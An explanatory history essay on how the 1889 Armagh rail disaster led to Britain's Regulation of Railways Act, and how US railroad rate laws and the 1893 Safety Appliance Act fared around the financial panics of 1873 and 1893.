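Parliament finally gave the Board of Trade power over the brakes and signals of working railways in August 1889, after a collision near Armagh, in the north of Ireland, on June 12. No financial crash prompted the law. The City of Glasgow Bank had failed in 1878, and the next panic, over the merchant bank Barings, was more than a year away. The case gives a rough idea of how much an accident can change safety law without a financial crash.

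### What failed on the hill

Major-General C. S. Hutchinson, a Board of Trade railway inspector, investigated the collision. The inspectorate dated from 1840. Sinton Family Trees' *Armagh Train Disaster on 12th June 1889* reproduces his report.

A Sunday school excursion left Armagh for the seaside in a train of 15 vehicles. The driver had expected 13 and at first refused to take the train without a second engine. The line out of Armagh climbs for about three miles, and the engine stalled some 200 yards short of the top.

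Elliott, the chief clerk in a traffic manager's office, was in charge and decided to split the train. The engine would take the front five vehicles to the next station and come back for the other ten. The train's vacuum brake worked on every carriage, but the engine applied it by sucking air out of a pipe that ran the length of the train. Once the crew uncoupled the pipe, the rear carriages lost that brake. Only one hand brake in the last carriage and some stones under the wheels held the ten loaded vehicles on a steep slope.

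To get moving again, the driver let the engine roll back slightly. That nudged the rear vehicles, which crushed the stones and ran away down the hill.

An ordinary passenger train was coming up behind them on the same single track, having left Armagh about 20 minutes after the excursion. Drivers needed a token to enter the line, which kept trains from meeting head-on, but the rules let one train follow another after a wait. The staff at Armagh had no way to know that the excursion had stalled. The second driver saw the carriages coming from about 500 yards away and had braked to about 5 miles an hour when they hit his train. They had rolled a mile and a half and were moving at perhaps 40 miles an hour.

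Hutchinson counted 78 dead, 22 of them aged 15 or younger, and 260 injured. Later counts, including one from ORR, today's British rail regulator, put the deaths at 80. Staff had locked many carriage doors on both sides, as was common on children's excursions, and this probably stopped some passengers from jumping out while the train was still moving slowly.

Hutchinson held Elliott most responsible. When Hutchinson repeated the climb with the same engine and a similar train, they went up at a steady 15 miles an hour. In testing, the hand brake also held ten carriages when the front of the train bumped them. So on the day of the accident, either the guard hadn't put the brake fully on, or a passenger had meddled with it while the guard was outside placing stones. Elliott had split the train to save time, but Hutchinson calculated that this would have saved almost none, since the following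 train could have pushed the excursion over the top.

Hutchinson looked beyond the clerk's carelessness and wrote that a brake that applied itself when the train came apart would "in all human probability" have prevented the collision. In 1878 he had investigated a collision between two halves of a divided train on the same company's line, the Great Northern Railway of Ireland, and said that an automatic brake would have prevented it. The company's secretary replied that the existing brake was only on trial. Eleven years later, the same type of brake failed at Armagh, as the minister confirmed to the Commons, according to Hansard.

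### Three remedies and how they work

The Regulation of Railways Act 1889 let the Board of Trade order any passenger railway to adopt three existing safety measures by a set date.

The block system divides a line into sections and allows only one train into a section at a time. The signalman at the start of a section keeps his signal at danger until the signalman at the far end telegraphs that the section is clear. Anthony Mundella, a president of the Board of Trade, described the system in 1886 as replacing an interval of time between trains with an interval of space. At Armagh it would have kept the second train at the platform. Hutchinson thought the runaway carriages would still have hit something, but more slowly, and perhaps only the buffers in a goods yard.

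Interlocking connects the levers that work the signals to the levers that move the points, the movable rails that send a train onto one track or another. A signalman then cannot signal a train forward unless the points are set for it, and cannot clear two trains onto crossing paths.

The third remedy was a continuous automatic brake. "Continuous" means that one person can work it on every carriage. Arthur Peel, a former minister, told the Commons about a London and North Western train that in 1877 had 1,500 yards' warning of a gap in the rails and still ran into it at six miles an hour. Some of the wheels were hot afterwards and others cold, because four men had put on their separate brakes at different moments. "Automatic" means that the brake comes on if the pipe breaks. The usual design is the reverse of the one at Armagh, with air pressure or a vacuum in the pipe holding the brakes off.

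### Thirty years of advice

The Board of Trade had told railway companies in an 1858 circular that most trains had too little brake power. A royal commission on railway accidents, which sat from 1874 to 1877, recommended that the law require enough brake power to stop any train within 500 yards. It also wanted the Board to have wider powers. In August 1877 the Board issued its conditions for a good brake, which were close to those in the 1889 Act.

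Meanwhile, Parliament relied on publicity. An Act of 1873 made railway companies report each year how much of their line had the block system and interlocking, and from 1878 they also had to report on brakes. Hansard's record of an 1879 debate gives the results for ten of the principal companies. They worked between 16 and 77 percent of their lines on the block system in 1873, and between 67 and 94 percent by the end of 1878. The share of their points with interlocking rose from between 27 and 40 percent in 1870 to between 44 and 56 percent.

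That success for disclosure continued. By the end of 1885, 9,583 of 10,479 miles of double track, about 91 percent, had the block system. Passenger deaths in train accidents fell from 76 in 1874 to 6 in 1885.

Companies adopted continuous brakes more slowly, and those furthest behind made very little progress. Hansard shows that a week after Armagh, the minister accepted figures showing that 18 percent of the rolling stock on English lines still had no continuous brake and 22 percent had one that failed the Board's conditions. In Scotland, 40 percent had none. Hansard also records that the Great Northern of Ireland used the block system on 23 of its 518 miles and had no engine or carriage with an approved brake. Publicity seems to have worked on companies that cared about their reputation and could afford to protect it.

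### Why the companies objected

Cost was one objection. One director said in 1879 that an automatic brake would cost about £60 for each engine and up to £30 for each carriage, or as much as £80,000 for his whole company, plus £5,000 or £6,000 a year in upkeep. Another said in 1886 that working the block system cost the Great Northern in England about £120,000 a year. Henry Robertson, an engineer who had helped raise the money for lines in Wales, objected that the 1886 bill would treat rich and poor railways alike, when lines in poor districts already had trouble finding investors.

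This argument had some merit. In the 1886 debate, according to Hansard, Mundella told the House about two companies whose lines ran side by side. One was well equipped, while the other paid no dividend, had no interlocking, and had accident after accident. The Board could do nothing until that company came to Parliament for new powers and had to bargain. Robertson saw such companies as a reason for leniency, but their passengers had the most to gain from a law.

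The other objection was that directors would stop feeling answerable for safety once the state took charge of it. Lord Sandon, the president of the Board of Trade in 1879, refused to make brakes compulsory for this reason. He added that a government minimum soon becomes the most anybody does, that a law would freeze a design that might be out of date by 1890, and that an army of inspectors would follow. In 1886 Mundella, a Liberal, was still worried about the transfer of responsibility to the state.

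This argument depends on companies paying for their accidents, and MPs disagreed about whether they did. The MP Francis Channing calculated that compensation for injuries came to at most a halfpenny per train mile, out of a running cost of 30 pence or more. J. C. Bolton of the Caledonian Railway answered that one recent accident had cost the company £55,000, about 1 percent of dividend, on a train that had earned about £10 in fares. Both could be right if bills that large were rare. Such a bill worries a prosperous company but has little effect on one with no dividend to lose.

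The Act dealt fairly well with the objection that a law would freeze brake design, because it set conditions for brakes instead of naming a make. A brake had to act instantly, apply itself if its connection failed, work on every vehicle, be in daily use and be durable. According to Hansard, Lord Balfour, who took the bill through the Lords, said that several brakes already in regular service met all of these conditions.

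### Seventy-nine days

In May 1888, Sir Michael Hicks Beach, the president of the Board of Trade, promised to legislate on railway safety when he could. On March 5, 1889, Channing asked him when he would do so. According to Hansard, Hicks Beach replied, "Other subjects must have precedence of this."

The Armagh accident happened fourteen weeks later. On June 18 Hicks Beach said he would consider a bill that session if Hutchinson blamed the brake. Hutchinson signed his report on July 8, and the first bill followed on July 15. Its clauses on couplings, meant to stop railwaymen from having to step between wagons to join them, met what Hicks Beach called "very large and persistent opposition". Hansard records that he offered to strike them out on July 23, but a single MP objected and the House had to postpone the bill. Two days later the leader of the House said that the bill "must take its chance".

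Hicks Beach withdrew the bill and brought in a shorter one on July 30. According to the Irish Statute Book's *Regulation of Railways Act 1889*, it became law on August 30, just over eleven weeks after the collision.

### Outrage or a ready standard?

Public outrage is the obvious explanation for how quickly Parliament acted, and the timing is hard to explain without it. The Board had published its conditions for brakes in 1877. Joseph Chamberlain had introduced a bill with similar powers in 1884, and Channing had tried again in 1886, supported by nearly 200 petitions from railway workers, but neither bill became law. Trade unions had passed resolutions for years. The only thing that changed between March and July 1889 was that 78 people died, many of them children on a Sunday school outing. Within five days of the accident, Dublin's city corporation called for legislation.

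But outrage doesn't explain the Act's contents well. The Act covers interlocking, which had no part in the Armagh collision, but leaves out couplings, which killed railwaymen far more regularly. Mundella had told the House in 1886 that 6,584 railway workers had died in the companies' service in eleven years, and crushing between wagons was a common cause of death.

The difference fits the idea that Parliament could act quickly only where a standard already existed. Companies had been fitting interlocking for decades and reporting on it since 1873, and the inspectors knew what good practice looked like. There were many rival inventions for couplings and no agreement on which to use. Hicks Beach had said in March that he needed more information about them, and Mundella had not wanted the Board to judge between them. Even Channing, who wanted the clause, thought that the government had drafted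 it badly and that a simple standard of safety might have passed.

The coupling case isn't a clean test, though. Couplings killed workers, who had less pull in Parliament than passengers, and the owners of private wagons fought the clause hard. Interlocking is better evidence, because nobody was angry about it that summer. Parliament probably acted when it did because of Armagh and took the law's contents from the Board's long-standing advice. The session was nearly over, and a bill would almost certainly have run out of time if Parliament had first had to work out what a safe brake was. Even this bill drew few members. Hansard notes that during the second reading on August 2, somebody had the House counted to check that 40 members were present.

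The inspectors mattered as much after the Act as before it. The Board did not have to recruit Sandon's army of inspectors, because it could start with the officers who already investigated accidents. Enforcement was still slow. A year later the Board had not issued orders to many of the main companies, having delayed them while its inspectors conferred with a committee of managers about trains that carried both goods and passengers.

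The Great Northern of Ireland got its order on November 20, 1890, with 18 months to comply, so its deadline fell almost three years after Armagh. At the end of 1890 it had the block system on only 14 percent of its double track and less than 9 percent of its single track, according to Hansard.

The Act also provided for companies that said they could not afford to comply. A railway under an order could borrow the cost, as certified by the Board, at up to 5 percent interest, and the new lenders could rank equal to or ahead of the existing bondholders. The Earl of Morley told the Lords that this was a very strong power and assumed that only very poor and small railways would use it. The Great Northern of Ireland received permission to raise £60,220. The Board could only give permission, so the company still had to find investors willing to lend, which was easier in 1890 than it would have been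 during a railway crash.

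## United States, 1871 to 1887: railroad rate laws before and after the Panic of 1873

American railroads killed many people in the 1870s, but the railroad laws that divided the Midwest regulated prices. Between 1871 and 1874, Illinois, Minnesota, Wisconsin and Iowa all limited what railroads could charge, and Illinois also limited the price of storing grain. People called these the Granger laws, after the Grange, a farmers' society founded in 1867. The Panic of 1873 came between the first and last of these laws. By the spring of 1878, three of the four states had repealed theirs, and Congress did not pass one of its own until 1887.

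### Rate laws from before the panic

Midwestern railroads usually competed with one another in the big towns but not at the stations in between. They cut their prices in the towns and raised them at the stations to make up the difference, so a farmer could pay more than a merchant whose freight traveled farther. Farmers also depended on Chicago's grain elevators, tall warehouses that could hold 500,000 to 1,000,000 bushels each, according to American Heritage. A handful of firms owned the elevators and agreed with one another on what to charge.

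Illinois passed the first Granger law in 1871, as Ranney explains in *A Rebellion of Giants* (2015). Minnesota also set maximum rates that year. The Illinois Supreme Court struck down the Illinois law because it allowed no exceptions. In May 1873 the legislature replaced it with a law under which a commission drew up maximum rates, and a railroad that charged more could try to justify its price to a jury. The next month voters removed the judge who had written the court's decision.

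Support for regulating railroad rates in the other two states predated the Panic. Iowa's governor, Cyrus Carpenter, used his 1872 inaugural address to reject the railroads' claim that the law could not control their prices, and the State Grange asked for maximum rates in January 1873, according to Throne's *The Repeal of the Iowa Granger Law, 1878*. Wisconsin's governor also asked for control of rates in 1872, according to the Wisconsin Court System's *Articles on Wisconsin legal history*.

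The crash can't explain the first laws, which passed before it, but it probably helped the later ones. Iowa and Wisconsin held state elections within two months of the panic, while crop prices were falling. In Wisconsin, a coalition of Grangers, Democrats and liquor interests won every statewide office. The winners in both states passed rate laws the following March.

### Jay Cooke and the Northern Pacific

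The American railroad network doubled from 35,000 miles to 70,000 between 1865 and 1872, and at its peak, railroad construction took nearly 5 percent of national income. These figures come from *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression* (Ahamed, 2026), an article that compares the railroad boom to AI. Companies built competing lines side by side, many in thinly settled parts of Michigan, Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. By the fall of 1872, barely 100 of about 350 railroads paid a dividend.

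Bonds paid for more than three-quarters of the railroad construction. A company can skip a dividend in a bad year, but if it skips the interest on its bonds, the bondholders can take it to court. Relying on bonds also meant that funding stopped sooner than it had in Britain, where shareholders still owed their instalments. An American railroad that was selling bonds as it built had to stop building when investors stopped buying them.

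Jay Cooke, the best-known banker in the country, had promised to raise $100 million for the Northern Pacific, a line from Lake Superior to Puget Sound on the Pacific coast. The war between France and Prussia had unsettled the European investors he needed, and by the start of 1873 he had raised $14 million. He began lending the railroad his own bank's deposits, which customers could withdraw at any time, although the railroad would not earn money for years. On September 18, 1873, the big New York banks refused to lend him more and his bank closed. The New York Stock Exchange then shut for ten days.

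Within two years of the Panic of 1873, a third of the country's railroad bonds had stopped paying interest. Histories often repeat a count of 89 bankruptcies among 364 railroads. The total mileage affected is harder to determine because the standard yearly series on railroad receiverships begins only in 1876. That year, courts took charge of 42 companies with about 6,700 miles of line, roughly 9 percent of the network. The depression lasted until 1879.

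Some writers blamed the Grangers for the crash. W. W. Grosvenor wrote in 1877 that it was the immediate effect of Granger legislation, though he allowed for other causes. But only Illinois and Minnesota had rate laws by September 1873, and Cooke's trouble in Europe and the unprofitable duplicate lines explain the crash better.

### Wisconsin's Potter Law

Wisconsin's governor approved the Potter Law, the strictest of the Granger laws, on March 11, 1874, and it took effect at the end of April. The law, *An Act relating to railroads, express and telegraph companies*, divided railroads into three classes and capped passenger fares at 3 cents a mile for the three largest companies, 3.5 cents for three mid-sized ones, and 4 cents for all the others.

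The Act set maximum rates by distance for bulk goods on the six larger railroads. They could charge no more than 6 cents per hundred pounds of grain for the first 25 miles, 4 cents for the next 25, and 2 cents for each further 25, with a lower charge beyond 200 miles. A hundred-mile trip therefore cost at most 14 cents per hundred pounds, or $2.80 a ton. Rates for most other freight could not exceed those of June 1, 1873. Freight that only crossed the state was exempt.

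A railroad that charged more than the cap lost the right to any payment for that shipment, and the customer could sue for three times the excess. Under the Act, three commissioners, who could not have an interest in railroads, could lower the caps but not raise any that proved too low. The Act had no safety provisions.

Alexander Mitchell, president of the Milwaukee & St. Paul, told the governor that the law was "confiscation". He estimated that it would take about 25 percent of his company's gross earnings and more than three-quarters of its net income. The two figures are consistent if costs stay the same. A railroad that takes in $100 and spends $67 running its trains has $33 left for interest, dividends and restoring its credit. If it takes in $25 less, it has $8 left.

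Mitchell may well have overstated the cut. The cap on grain rates for a hundred-mile haul works out to 2.8 cents per ton-mile, while his railroad's average for all freight was 2.50 cents in 1873. The comparison is rough because long hauls, which cost less per mile, pull that average down. The average then fell to 2.38 cents in 1874 and 2.10 in 1875, a drop of 16 percent in two years, but it had fallen 18 percent between 1869 and 1871, before there was a rate law.

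Mitchell and Albert Keep, president of the Chicago & North Western, refused to obey. In May, the state asked its supreme court to cancel the companies' charters, according to the Wisconsin Historical Society's *Potter Law (1874)*. The railroads' creditors then asked a federal court to block the law, arguing that it weakened their bonds, but they lost in July. On September 15 the state court upheld the law and gave the railroads until October 1 to comply. Chief Justice Edward Ryan rejected the railroads' claim that the law would ruin them, comparing the legislature to a surgeon who cuts to save a life.

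The companies did better outside court. They argued that nobody would lend to a state that set prices by statute, and in January 1876 the presidents of the two big railroads each signed an introduction to a pamphlet making that argument. The economist Arthur Hadley gave the standard account in his 1885 book *Railroad Transportation*. In the second year of the law, no Wisconsin railroad paid a dividend and only four paid interest on their bonds. Construction had stopped and foreign investors stayed away. According to Hadley, the men who had passed the law then hurried to repeal it.

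The Wisconsin Legislature repealed the caps on February 24, 1876, less than two years after passing them. Its *An Act to amend chapter two hundred and seventy-three* replaced the three commissioners with one and banned "unreasonable" prices without defining them. But the act kept more control over the railroads than Hadley's account suggests. The three largest railroads could not charge more than the Milwaukee had charged in June 1872, and a customer could still sue for triple damages.

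The new commissioner had to inspect each railroad with regard to "the public safety and convenience", a duty that the Potter Law had not mentioned. The legislature gave him no power to order repairs, so, like the British inspectors of 1840, he could only inspect a bad bridge and report on it.

### Minnesota and Iowa

Minnesota repealed its new rate law sooner, on March 8, 1875. That law, passed in 1874, had let commissioners set rates. The Minnesota Legislature's *An Act providing for the appointment and election of a railroad commissioner* put one elected official in charge, banned unreasonable prices and required each company to report its debts, costs and unsold land every year. Wisconsin copied much of the wording the next year, including the safety inspections.

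Iowa kept its railroad rate law for four years. The legislature passed it by 39 votes to 9 in one chamber and 93 to 4 in the other, although the State Grange had advised against it. The Grange's committee wanted commissioners to study the subject first, and opposed what it called a "cast iron tariff". The legislature gave the governor only $10,000 to enforce the law, and he could not sue until 20 taxpayers in a county had complained.

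The Burlington, one of the state's five main railroads, ignored the law, while the Rock Island said it would obey as an experiment. All of the railroads raised their charges on freight that crossed the state line, which Iowa could not control. The editor of a Fort Dodge newspaper reported that this had added 5.5 cents a bushel to the cost of shipping wheat out. Cheap freight inside Iowa helped merchants in the Mississippi River towns of Dubuque and Davenport undersell their rivals in Chicago, and by 1876 these merchants were the law's most active defenders. A repeal bill failed that year.

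The Illinois Central then hired Charles Aldrich, a local politician, to tour northern Iowa, where railroads were scarce. He reported on who might be hostile and helped friendly candidates for the legislature. He also traveled east to find a newspaper that would attack the law, and the New York Tribune ran an editorial on Iowa and its railroads in November 1877. Over the winter, Iowa papers repeatedly told readers that eastern investors would not invest in the state until the law was repealed. Many editors believed this without prompting from the railroads, as Throne notes.

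Some companies made the threat directly. When residents of Linn County asked the North Western to extend its line, its general manager answered on February 15, 1878, that it was "useless to talk about such extensions under existing statutes", but that the company might consider it if the legislature dropped fixed rates. Five weeks later, Iowa's legislature voted 55 to 43 and 29 to 21 to replace the caps with a board of three commissioners, which had little power and was funded by a tax on the railroads.

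The legislature received 95 petitions about the law, and 68 of them opposed repeal. Of those 68, 50 came from the eastern half of the state, which already had railroads. Most of the petitions for repeal came from western counties that were still hoping for a railroad.

### The depression, the threat or a bad law

The railroads claimed that rate laws had stopped construction. *The Effects of the Granger Acts* (Detrick, 1903) tested this claim by comparing the four Granger states with four neighbors that had no such laws: Indiana, Michigan, Nebraska and Missouri. Detrick used mileage figures that the railroads themselves had supplied to a manual, so any bias should have exaggerated the harm.

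| State | Rate laws | Growth in track, 1874–75 | Growth in track, 1876–77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 1871, replaced in 1873 and kept | 7.9% | 3.2% |
| Minnesota | 1871 and 1874, repealed in March 1875 | 2.1% | about 10% |
| Wisconsin | March 1874, repealed in February 1876 | 8.7% | 5.3% |
| Iowa | March 1874, repealed in March 1878 | 3.2% | 7.5% |
| Four neighbors together | None | 4.1% | 5.6% |

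Wisconsin built railroads faster under the Potter Law than any of the other seven states. Railroad net earnings in 1874 and 1875 were 30 percent above their 1871–72 average in Wisconsin, compared with 15 percent in the four neighboring states. No Wisconsin railroad paid a dividend, but neither did any railroad in 17 other states.

The 1874–75 mileage figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because companies finish track well after they raise the money for it. Wisconsin's network had grown by about a quarter in 1873 alone, and some of the mileage added in the next two years probably came from projects already under way. The railroads also defied the Potter Law until the fall of 1874, and the legislature softened its freight caps the following March, so the law was tested only briefly. Mileage figures also don't show the interest rate on new bonds, which may well have been higher in a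 Granger state.

The later figures address the first of these problems. If rate laws had cut off money, the damage should have shown up in 1876 and 1877. Iowa still had its law in those years, and its network grew faster than Wisconsin's, which no longer had one. Construction in Minnesota did speed up after repeal, but Nebraska's network grew by 13.6 percent without the state ever having had a rate law. Across the United States, construction fell from an average of 5,800 miles a year in 1871–73 to about 2,300 in the next five years, and it was slowest in the South, which had no Granger laws.

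The depression, then, is the best explanation for the missing railroads. It doesn't explain the repeals by itself, since crop prices were falling and farmers were unhappy in all of these states through 1878. But it made the railroads' threat believable and let them make it without giving up much. Companies that could not have sold bonds anyway could say they were holding back because of the law, and a county with no line could not tell the difference. Political scientists call this kind of pressure a capital strike. It works best on places that still need the investment, which fits the split between eastern and western Iowa.

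William Larrabee, who sat in the Iowa legislature throughout and later became governor, went further and alleged that railroad managers conspired to discredit the laws. There is good evidence of an organized campaign in Iowa, but much less that managers decided to forgo profitable lines.

The laws also had faults. Iowa's set the same caps for a railroad's weak branch lines as for its busy main line, and Wisconsin's commissioners could not raise a cap that was too low. Illinois could adjust its rates, and its law survived. With only four states, it is hard to tell whether the law survived because it was better designed or because Illinois differed in other ways, such as having a denser rail network and so less to fear from a threat to stop building. But the faults made repeal easier to defend, especially when a commission could replace the laws and the Grange itself had once asked for one.

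### From Munn to the Interstate Commerce Act

The repeals were nearly complete by March 1, 1877, when the Supreme Court decided the legal argument against the railroads in *Munn v. Illinois*, a case about grain elevators. Illinois had capped the price of storing grain in Chicago, and the firm Munn & Scott had refused to get the license the law required. The Court held, seven to two, that a state could regulate a private business that affected the public interest. Justice Stephen Field dissented, arguing that this reasoning would let a legislature set the price of almost anything.

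The U.S. Supreme Court decided the railroad cases the same day. It upheld Wisconsin's Potter Law, which the state had repealed a year earlier, and Iowa's law, which the state repealed a year later. It also said that, until Congress acted, Wisconsin could regulate fares of "domestic concern" even on a railroad that ran through several states. The states kept their commissions and now had a clear right to do more with them. Iowa strengthened its commission in 1888.

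The Court took back part of this in October 1886. The Wabash railroad had charged 15 cents per hundred pounds to carry goods to New York from Peoria, Illinois, and 25 cents from Gilman, which was 86 miles closer on the same route. Illinois prosecuted the railroad for discrimination. The Court ruled in *Wabash v. Illinois* that a state could not regulate any part of a journey that crossed its border, even the part inside the state and even if Congress had done nothing, which left interstate freight with no regulator.

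Six months after the panic, the House passed a railroad bill from George McCrary, an Iowa congressman, but it failed in the Senate. More bills followed over the next twelve years. By the summer of 1886 the House and the Senate had each passed a different bill, so they already had drafts to negotiate over when the *Wabash* decision came. Parliament similarly had the Board of Trade's conditions for brakes to work from after Armagh. President Grover Cleveland signed the Interstate Commerce Act on February 4, 1887, just over three months after *Wabash* and 13 years and 4 months after Cooke's bank closed.

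The Act required "reasonable and just" rates and made railroads publish them. It banned secret discounts and pools, in which competing railroads divided traffic or income so that none had a reason to cut prices. A railroad could no longer charge more for a short trip than for a longer one over the same line in the same direction, if conditions were substantially similar. The Act also created the Interstate Commerce Commission, which the courts soon weakened. The commission later took on safety work.

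### Who wanted the 1887 Act?

Merchants and other townspeople backed the Granger laws as well as farmers, which weakens the oldest explanation of railroad regulation, that farmers were behind it. Miller's *Railroads and the Granger Laws* (1971) traced those laws largely to merchants and shippers in towns that were losing business because of how railroads set their prices. Bailey's *The Passage and Repeal of Iowa's Granger Law, 1868-1878* (1974) makes the same case for Iowa, where small businessmen as well as farmers wanted regulation. Atkinson's *Popular Sovereignty and Railroad Regulation* finds that lawyers, passengers and townspeople also supported the Potter Law. Farmers were also divided, and those without a railroad often opposed regulation for fear of never getting one, according to the University of Groningen's *The Granger Laws*.

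Merchants also pressed for a federal law. New York's wholesalers complained that railroads gave better rates to rival ports, and independent oil producers in Pennsylvania complained about Standard Oil's discounts. John Reagan of Texas, who led the effort in the House, took up the oil producers' cause.

Gabriel Kolko argued in *Railroads and Regulation* (1965) that the railroads themselves were the most important supporters of federal regulation. They had tried for years to stop price wars by forming pools, but members cheated and courts would not enforce the agreements. Kolko's evidence is mostly what executives wrote and said. In 1884, for example, an officer of the Pennsylvania Railroad said that most railroads would be delighted to have a commission set their rates if it guaranteed them a 6 percent dividend. In this account, a crash leads to regulation because companies left competing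 for too little traffic ask the government to end their price wars.

The ban on pools is the main difficulty for Kolko's claim that the railroads got the Act they wanted. Railroads that wanted government help with prices wanted legal pools above all, and the Act made every pool a crime. Kolko also quotes only some executives. Charles Perkins, who ran the Burlington, opposed federal control. Kolko's evidence does show that by the 1880s many managers preferred one federal commission to a different law in every state, but that is a weaker claim.

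In 1989, Thomas Gilligan, William Marshall and Barry Weingast compared congressional votes with the economic interests in members' districts, such as railroads and short- and long-distance shippers. They concluded that the Act was a bargain that favored railroads and short-distance shippers at the expense of long-distance ones. The text of the Act is consistent with a bargain, since Reagan's House bill supplied the ban on pools and the Senate bill, which the railroads disliked less, supplied the commission.

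The rule about short trips shows how railroads and some of their angriest customers could both gain. Suppose a railroad charges 15 cents from Peoria and 25 cents from Gilman, as the Wabash did, and now has to stop. It can lower the Gilman price to 15 cents, raise the Peoria price to 25, or set both prices somewhere in between. It would not raise the Peoria price on its own, because a rival would take the business. If every rival is under the same rule, they all have a reason to raise it, so the law has some of the effect of a pool. Shippers at Gilman might pay less while shippers at Peoria pay more.

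Also in 1989, Robin Prager used share prices to test whether investors expected the railroads to gain from the Act. Prager checked whether railroad shares moved more than usual on days when news changed the Act's chances of passing. A consistent rise when passage became more likely would support Kolko, and a consistent fall would support the shippers. The results were mixed and do not settle the matter. Investors often knew before a vote what Congress would do, so prices had already moved. Also, most shares traded in New York in the 1880s were railroad shares, which leaves few others to compare them with.

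## United States, 1893 to 1911: a railroad safety law that met a depression

The 1887 law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission did not cover accidents, but the commission took up safety because freight trains were killing and maiming the men who worked on them. On March 2, 1893, President Benjamin Harrison signed the Safety Appliance Act, which gave railroads until January 1, 1898 to fit automatic couplers and power brakes. By the end of 1893, about a quarter of the network was bankrupt. This is the most direct railway example of what happens to a safety law when the industry runs out of money before the deadline.

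### Coupling and braking by hand

Most American freight cars were joined by a link and pin. To couple two cars, a man stood between them while an engine pushed one toward the other. He guided an iron link into a socket by hand and dropped a pin through it as the cars met. He could lose fingers or a hand if he was slow, and the cars could crush him if he tripped. According to ORHF, a rail heritage group, missing fingers were the mark of an experienced man. Some railroads issued sticks for guiding the link, but the men didn't use them.

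Stopping the train was worse, because each car had its own hand brake, which a man worked from the roof. Brakemen ran along the tops of moving cars and jumped between them, even at night and in icy weather, and many fell or hit low bridges.

In the year of the Act, one trainman in nine was injured and one in 115 died, according to *The Federal Railroad Safety Program*, an official history (McDonald, 1993). Coupling cars killed 310 trainmen and injured 8,753, which was 44 percent of their casualties. In 1889, American trainmen died at twice the rate of British ones, 8.52 per thousand against 4.26, according to Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*. Aldrich adds that these deaths cost the companies very little. Courts usually denied compensation if the worker had accepted the risk of the job or a workmate had caused the accident. Surveys from about 1900 found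 that only half of the families of men killed at work received anything, on average about half a year's pay.

### Coffin, the unions and the commissioners

Lorenzo Coffin, an Iowa farmer, joined the state's railroad commission in 1883. The commission investigated the deaths of passengers but not those of trainmen, which one of its reports had called an inevitable part of the job. In *Safety Appliances on the Railroads*, Coffin (1903) described the campaign that followed, in which he sent two thousand letters to newspapers in a single day and spoke at any church or union that would have him. He wrote from memory and gave himself most of the credit.

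The first obstacle was that nobody had a brake that worked on a long freight train. Air brakes were common on passenger trains, but on a fifty-car train the front brakes took hold well before the rear ones, and the rear cars smashed into those ahead. The railroads' own engineers tested the available designs at Burlington, Iowa, in 1886 and again in 1887, and all of them failed. George Westinghouse, the inventor of the air brake, then spent about three months reworking his design. That September, a fifty-car train going 40 miles an hour downhill stopped within 500 feet, which moved Coffin to tears. The car builders' association settled on a standard type of automatic coupler at about the same time.

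So Congress had something to require, which Parliament had lacked for couplings in 1889.

State laws were not enough, because a freight car with the coupler that Massachusetts required might travel to a state that required a different one, and the two might not lock together. In 1890 Iowa passed a law that Coffin had drafted, and Nebraska copied it, but the state commissioners had already asked for federal action at a conference in Washington in 1889. Edward Moseley, the federal commission's secretary, collected casualty figures from the railroads and wrote much of the material that congressional committees published. The railroad unions, which had more than 100,000 members, sent petitions.

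The companies' main objection was the cost, which one of their letters put at $75 a car, or $75 million in all. The southern lines fought hardest, but the Vanderbilt lines privately encouraged Coffin. Companies that had already bought automatic couplers still had to handle other companies' cars, so their men would keep getting hurt until every railroad had them. That gave some of the richer railroads a reason to want a law.

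The Senate passed the bill on February 11, 1893, with ten votes against. Opponents in the House blocked a vote through an all-night session, so supporters turned to a procedure that required a two-thirds majority. The House passed it on February 27 by 181 to 85, a few votes more than it needed.

No single disaster like Armagh prompted the American law. Williams-Searle, reviewing Aldrich's book on railroad accidents, describes how the public overlooked the "little accident" that killed one worker at a time. The commission's national casualty statistics, which first appeared around 1890, showed how many such deaths there were in total, but the campaign for the law still took several years.

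### What the Act required

From January 1, 1898, every train in interstate traffic had to have enough cars with power brakes for the engineer to control its speed without men setting brakes from the roofs. Every car had to have couplers that locked on impact and that workers could release without going between the cars. The penalty was $100 per violation. The Act also let a worker hurt by an illegal car sue even if he had known about the car and stayed in the job. A railroad that complied could refuse other companies' unequipped cars.

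Congress's *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads* covered only companies in interstate commerce, which left room for dispute over which cars counted. Its more important weakness was that the commission could, after a hearing, extend the deadline for any railroad that showed good cause.

### A quarter of the network in receivership

The Philadelphia and Reading failed shortly before Harrison signed the Act. According to San José State University, the Erie followed in July, the Northern Pacific in August, the Union Pacific in October and the Santa Fe in December. The yearly series on railroad receiverships lists 74 companies with about 29,000 miles of line for 1893, more than four times the mileage listed for 1876.

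At the end of 1893, Bradstreet's reported that receivers held 24 percent of the country's railroad mileage and 21 percent of railroad share capital, counting the railroads that had failed earlier. Wikipedia's *Panic of 1893* gives the whole network as about 177,000 miles, so receivers were running about 42,000. The railroads added only about 4,200 miles in the next two years. In mid-1896 receivers still held 151 railroads, which made up about a sixth of the network.

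The crash of 1893 affected the whole economy. *The Depression of 1893* gives two estimates of unemployment in 1894, 18.4 and 12.3 percent. In both sets of estimates, unemployment stayed above 10 percent until 1899.

The trainmen were lucky that the bill came to a vote before the crash. It barely got the two-thirds it needed in February, over the objection that it would cost $75 million, and it would probably have failed in the autumn. The law was not repealed after the crash, and nobody seems to have come close to trying. It was easier for the railroads to wait and then ask for more time.

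### Half the cars by the deadline

The commission's yearly statistics show how fast the railroads installed the equipment. The casualty rates below are calculated from counts that McDonald reprints. Each year ends on June 30.

| Year | Share of cars and locomotives with automatic couplers | Share with train brakes | Coupling injuries per 1,000 trainmen | Coupling deaths per 1,000 trainmen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
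| 1894 | 27% | 25% | 34.6 | 1.13 |
| 1895 | 31% | 28% | 38.5 | 1.20 |
| 1896 | 41% | 34% | 39.6 | 0.96 |
| 1897 | 51% | 39% | 29.1 | 0.91 |
| 1898 | 67% | 47% | 31.0 | 1.07 |
| 1899 | 81% | 57% | 28.3 | 1.01 |
| 1900 | 94% | 68% | 19.9 | 0.98 |

The share of equipment with automatic couplers rose most slowly in the worst part of the depression, by only four percentage points in a year. Railroads were buying few new cars, and new cars were the easiest way to get new couplers. The pace picked up as business recovered, but at the end of 1897 about half the fleet still lacked couplers that met the law's requirements.

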